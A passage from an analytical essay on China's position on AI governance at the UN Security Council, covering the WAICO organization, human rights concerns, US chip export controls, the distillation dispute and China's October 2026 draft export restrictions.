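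Small courses can still be worthwhile if they reach the officials who write a country's AI rules. But they don't address the shortage of data centres that Attaf described, and they leave China in charge of much of the teaching. Guyana told the Council in December 2024 that it was eagerly awaiting the global AI fund that a UN advisory body had recommended. A common fund would give recipients and other donors more say over what people learn and whose technology they use. China is not unusual in preferring to run its own aid. Britain told the same meeting that it had given £58 million for AI research in six African countries.

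### A new organization in Shanghai

China's most ambitious offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is not part of the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

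WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and the total had reached 38 by November. No Western country signed at the founding. India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were missing from SESEC's list of 37 members, so WAICO does not represent all developing countries.

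WAICO's council of members makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, WAICO has three priorities: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, also lists harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI among WAICO's functions. None of these functions gives WAICO the power to inspect AI systems or punish members.

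WAICO has had little time to deliver anything. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first member to approve the agreement only in November 2026, and that the organization was still preparing to become fully operational. Asia Times called WAICO worth engaging with, but expected governments to want "delivery, not just declarations".

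Ma saw no conflict between founding an organization outside the UN and calling the UN the main channel, and hoped that WAICO and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other. A main channel need not be the only one, and other organizations can also offer training courses. Western countries have their own bodies as well, such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which has links to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Guterres attended the signing, and according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He could hardly have criticized WAICO at the event in Shanghai, but he chose to attend.

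Critics see the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a rival to existing institutions. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* calls it a bid for a parallel structure outside Western influence. Two months before the signing, Basu (2026) argued in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* that China was moving beyond infrastructure and technical standards and trying to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance as a whole.

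Much depends on how WAICO handles standards. If its members adopted a common test for medical AI based on one that Chinese companies already use, Chinese products would pass at once, while others would need changes. WAICO's 38 members could then bring the test to the UN as established practice. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Chinese-led standards would be awkward for China, given Fu's objection to rules written by a few countries. WAICO includes a fifth of the UN's members, fewer than supported the American guidelines on military AI, which China stayed out of. China can fairly reply that any state may join WAICO, but the first standards will already be written when later members join.

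### Human rights and outside experts

China's approach also puts governments first, which worries people who care about human rights. Fu did tell the Council that AI policy must ensure "human dignity and human rights", and Ma mentioned people's dignity, rights and interests. But the only right Ma named in his five principles at the launch of the Global Dialogue was the right of countries to develop AI.

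Whether AI rules put human rights or sovereignty first matters when a government uses AI against its own people. Blinken told the Council that repressive regimes were using AI surveillance to target journalists and dissidents. Rules based on human rights would give the victims and other countries grounds to object, while rules that put sovereignty first would let the government call the matter an internal affair. In October 2024, Fu warned against using a technological edge to interfere in countries' internal affairs. A commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university, gives the difference between these approaches as one reason Europe stayed out of WAICO, since the Council of Europe bases its approach to AI on human rights.

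Basu, quoted in India's World, thinks China hopes to win developing countries over to a "state-centric governance vision", and that the American retreat from international talks on technology has made this easier. Kratsios promised that American security agencies would respect privacy and civil liberties, but under American law, which offers little protection to journalists in other countries.

Outside experts have a similar problem. Switzerland told the Council that AI governance would work only with the meaningful inclusion of everyone concerned, "State and non-State". Some caution is reasonable, because a few companies, mostly American, have the most expertise and the most money to send people to meetings, and unrestricted participation could give them more influence than most governments. Sierra Leone and several other countries complained to the Council about this concentration of power.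 But it does not justify keeping out universities and human rights groups, which are often the ones to find out what a government or a company is doing with AI.

China accepts independent experts on the UN's scientific panel, but WAICO is more closed. According to SESEC, WAICO's council can give observer status to other states and to intergovernmental organizations. SESEC does not mention companies, universities or campaign groups. The council can also set up working groups, and could invite independent researchers to join them.

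## Opposition to technology barriers

China's most persistent complaint about AI at the Security Council is that some governments keep technology from others. It objects to export controls, company blacklists and alliances that leave countries out. Fu and Ma never named the United States when they raised the subject, but they were evidently talking about American limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

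### Fu's argument

Fu made the case most fully in October 2024. He accused "individual countries" of stretching the idea of national security as an excuse to strangle other countries' high-tech businesses. He said their real aim was to protect a monopoly and hold back everyone else's development. He also accused them of deliberately cutting economic ties (decoupling) and forming small groups to shut out particular countries, and blamed them for unstable supply chains, wider development gaps and slower technological progress.

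Fu then argued that these divisions could do more harm to peace than the technology itself, and could end in confrontation. He cited Guterres's warning about a world with two markets and two sets of rules, in which every country has to pick a side.

Without that last step, Fu would have been describing a trade dispute, which is outside the Council's remit. The step is also the weakest part of his argument, because he did not explain how a trade barrier leads to war. Countries with separate technologies may have less to lose by fighting and fewer reasons to warn each other about accidents, but dependence is also dangerous if one country can threaten to cut another off. The chip controls have not prevented all cooperation. In September 2026 China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter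 grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Fu did not oppose every restriction, since in the same speech he supported "advancing non-proliferation goals", which means keeping dangerous technology from spreading. Both governments therefore accept that a country may refuse to sell some things to some buyers, but they disagree about which ones. Fu's speech implies that a restriction should have a real connection to security and should not single out countries or protect a commercial lead.

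### How the argument changed

By December 2024, China's complaint was shorter and more directly about developing countries. Fu said AI was "not a cake to be divided among a small group of people" and that barriers based on ideology undermined every country's right to use new technology on an equal footing. He added that decoupling went against the laws of the market economy.

Ma repeated most of this in September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, he also opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" and called on governments to remove "artificially imposed technological barriers".

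Others at the Council have shared part of China's concern. Guterres warned in December 2024 against "fragmented AI spheres", and Pakistan's defence minister said in 2025 that AI must not become a tool of technological monopoly, though neither blamed export controls. Russia was blunter than China. Its ambassador told the Council in December 2024 that the United States had just blacklisted four Russian technology companies, despite having sponsored a General Assembly resolution that called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. His main example, NtechLab, was not a very sympathetic one, because it makes facial recognition software, which police can use to pick protesters out of a crowd.

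In September 2026, Fu added that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services according to its needs and the market, and he encouraged open-source AI, which others can download and adapt. Xinhua also reports a more specific security argument, that exclusive groups would split technical standards and leave countries with AI systems that could not work together. This partly explains why divisions might be dangerous. For example, if two countries test AI in incompatible ways, one may not understand the other's warning about a faulty system.

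A right to choose also serves China's commercial interests. Chinese models have gained users abroad because they are cheap and improving, so China has more to gain from open AI markets than it did in 2024.

### The American controls

The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022, requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. A year later, the US government closed some of the gaps. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, the new limits depended on a chip's computing power, both in total and relative to its size. The second measure makes it harder to avoid the rules by selling smaller chips that a buyer can combine. The government also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and Biren.

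On 2 December 2024, 17 days before Fu's "cake" speech, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and of more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organizations to its blacklist, the Entity List. Fu did not mention these measures, but they were the obvious background to his remarks, which he made at a meeting chaired by the American Secretary of State.

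The United States has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. On 29 September 2025, it extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them, according to *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the Chinese trade scholar Cui. It suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce in November. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. But controls on the most advanced American chips were still in place in October 2026, according to AsiaOne.

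The US decision to allow H200 chip sales to China in return for a payment to the Treasury weakened its case for export controls, because the payment does not reduce any danger the chips pose.

### The case for them

American officials justify the chip export controls on military grounds. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the 2023 rules were meant to limit China's access to chips that could fuel breakthroughs in AI and in computers critical to its armed forces, according to the IET, a British engineering body. The same chip can train a chatbot or software that recognizes targets, and the Chinese military has bought AI for target recognition. An exporter cannot easily tell how a buyer will use a chip once it is in a data centre, so a promise of civilian use gives little assurance.

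The officials also claimed that the controls were narrow. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, popularized the phrase "small yard, high fence" and said in 2023 that the restrictions covered "a narrow slice of technology". China could still buy ordinary chips for phones, cars and household appliances. Fu replied in October 2024 that the small yard had become a "large yard with Iron Curtain". The metaphor is excessive, but he was right that the controls had expanded, since the United States had added chips, equipment and companies to them almost every year.

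US policy gives some support to Fu's claim about monopoly. In September 2022, Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. His goal was security, because a country with much better chips would probably have better weapons and intelligence. In practice, though, trying to stay as far ahead as possible is hard to distinguish from holding a rival back.

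Blinken did not mention the controls in the Council in December 2024, and Kratsios did not answer Ma's complaint in 2025. Kratsios offered American technology to "allies and trade partners", which implies that other countries might not get it.

### The distillation dispute

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American AI models through "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a company might send an American model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers.

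In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). AI companies do commonly distil their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products, and companies that agree to those terms are bound by them even if the technique is standard.

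The accusation is not entirely consistent with the rest of the American case, because it partly concerns lost commercial advantage, which Fu says is the real concern behind the talk of national security. But it also concerns security, because a distilled model could give the Chinese military abilities that the chip controls were supposed to delay.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chip controls have probably held back Chinese AI models, though it is hard to say by how much, because nobody can observe how good the models would be if their makers had been able to buy any chip they wanted. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Chinese companies are narrowing the gap with workarounds.

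DeepSeek's R1 model, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was built on a model trained on Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed these chips to stay within the 2022 limits, and the United States banned them a year later. People often cite R1 as proof that the controls failed, but it is better evidence that the first version was badly drawn than that chips do not matter.

Distillation makes it even harder to judge how well the controls have worked. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the controls may have worked better than the small gap between American and Chinese models suggests, because Chinese companies used American models to make up for some of their lack of American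 chips.

### Did they harm other countries?

Companies in other countries lost business because of US export controls. The United States claims authority over some foreign products if they contain enough controlled American parts or were made with American technology. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, these rules effectively stopped ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers. The 2023 rules also restricted sales to 21 other countries, including Iran and Russia, partly because the United States feared that they would pass the technology on to China.

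In January 2025, the departing Biden administration proposed a broader rule that would cap the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy. China's commerce ministry said the rule would severely damage companies worldwide, including American ones (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*, 2025). Nvidia also objected. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. If the rule had stayed in place, it would have been China's best example of a technology barrier, since it would have limited many countries that posed no military threat.

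There is less evidence for Fu's claim that barriers widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Most developing countries could not afford large numbers of advanced chips anyway. Some may have benefited, because Chinese companies responded to the barriers by making cheap models that need less computing power.

### China's own restrictions

China also restricts exports, often soon after an American measure. It first put AI technologies on its list of restricted exports in August 2020, three weeks after Trump issued an executive order against TikTok, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. One addition was technology for recommending personalized content, which made TikTok successful.

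Two days before Fu's speech in October 2024, China's cabinet published new regulations on exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Trivium China's *State Council releases export control regs for dual-use items* (2024) notes that the regulations brought China's system closer to Western ones. Exporters must disclose who will use a product and what for, according to Caixin Global (2024). The regulations also let China control some products made abroad, an idea that Geopolitechs traces to the American rules. The day after the American announcement of 2 December, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons. The ban singled out one country, and 16 days later Fu condemned groups that "target certain countries".

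China's strongest measures have involved rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the American ownership rule, China announced controls that covered some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) found the terms similar to the American rules on foreign products, but noted that they covered a wide range of commercial goods "without reference to their national security applications". China suspended most of the new controls for a year under the November truce.

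### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, about three weeks after Fu told the Council that every country could choose its own AI, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology.

The proposed bans include technology for generating malicious code with AI and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The restricted list includes voiceprint recognition, the design of some advanced AI chips, and AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

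The exemptions matter as much as the list. Xinhua quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson on how the rules would apply:

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offer a model abroad through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Export technology that is already public through open source or research papers | Not covered |
| Release restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
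| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Export technology for generating malicious code with AI | Banned |

Exporters had to start registering the listed technologies at once, even though the consultation ran until 15 November. Six days after the announcement, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The speed was probably meant to reassure foreign customers. AsiaOne cites a July report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but the draft does not limit access to models offered online.

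The commerce ministry gave security as its first reason. It said that criminals or hostile governments could use some of these technologies to attack power grids, defence systems or government networks, and that it wanted AI to stay under human control. It described the list as "precise and limited" and not aimed at any country, and pointed out that all major economies control exports.

### Does China meet its own standard?

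The security case for the AI part of the draft is fairly strong. A ban on exporting tools that write malicious code is easy to defend, and so is protecting AI agents that serve the armed forces. China also proposes to ban exports of technology for making perovskite solar cells, a newer and potentially more efficient type in which Chinese companies lead the world. The security case for this ban is much weaker, because it is difficult to see how the technology poses a military threat.

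The aim of protecting a lead is also quite explicit in Chinese explanations of the draft. Cui told the Global Times that the catalogue safeguards China's economic and technological interests and keeps other countries from "cherry-picking" its best technology. The ministry promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). American officials could have written the same rule for chips, and it would make just as much sense if the purpose were commercial, since obsolete technology may be less dangerous but is also less profitable.

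The draft is less discriminatory than the American chip controls because it applies to buyers everywhere. However, China promised easier terms for some exports to WAICO members. Any country may join WAICO, so it is not an exclusive group in Fu's sense. But a government that stays out for political reasons would face some pressure to pick a side, because it would get worse access to Chinese technology.

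China's best defence is that its controls are milder and that the United States imposed restrictions first. The AI draft is milder, since it leaves most foreign users alone, but the rare-earth controls are not. The second claim weakens China's case, because if China restricts exports in response to American restrictions, then national security is at least partly an excuse, which is what Fu accused the United States of.

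The ministry's appeal to common practice is more honest, but it means China can object only to the extent of the American controls, not to the principle behind them. Under the draft, a Brazilian bank that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers to keep customer data private would need Beijing's permission, despite what Fu said about countries' right to choose. On 24 November, nine days after the consultation closed, Fu again urged the Council to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua.
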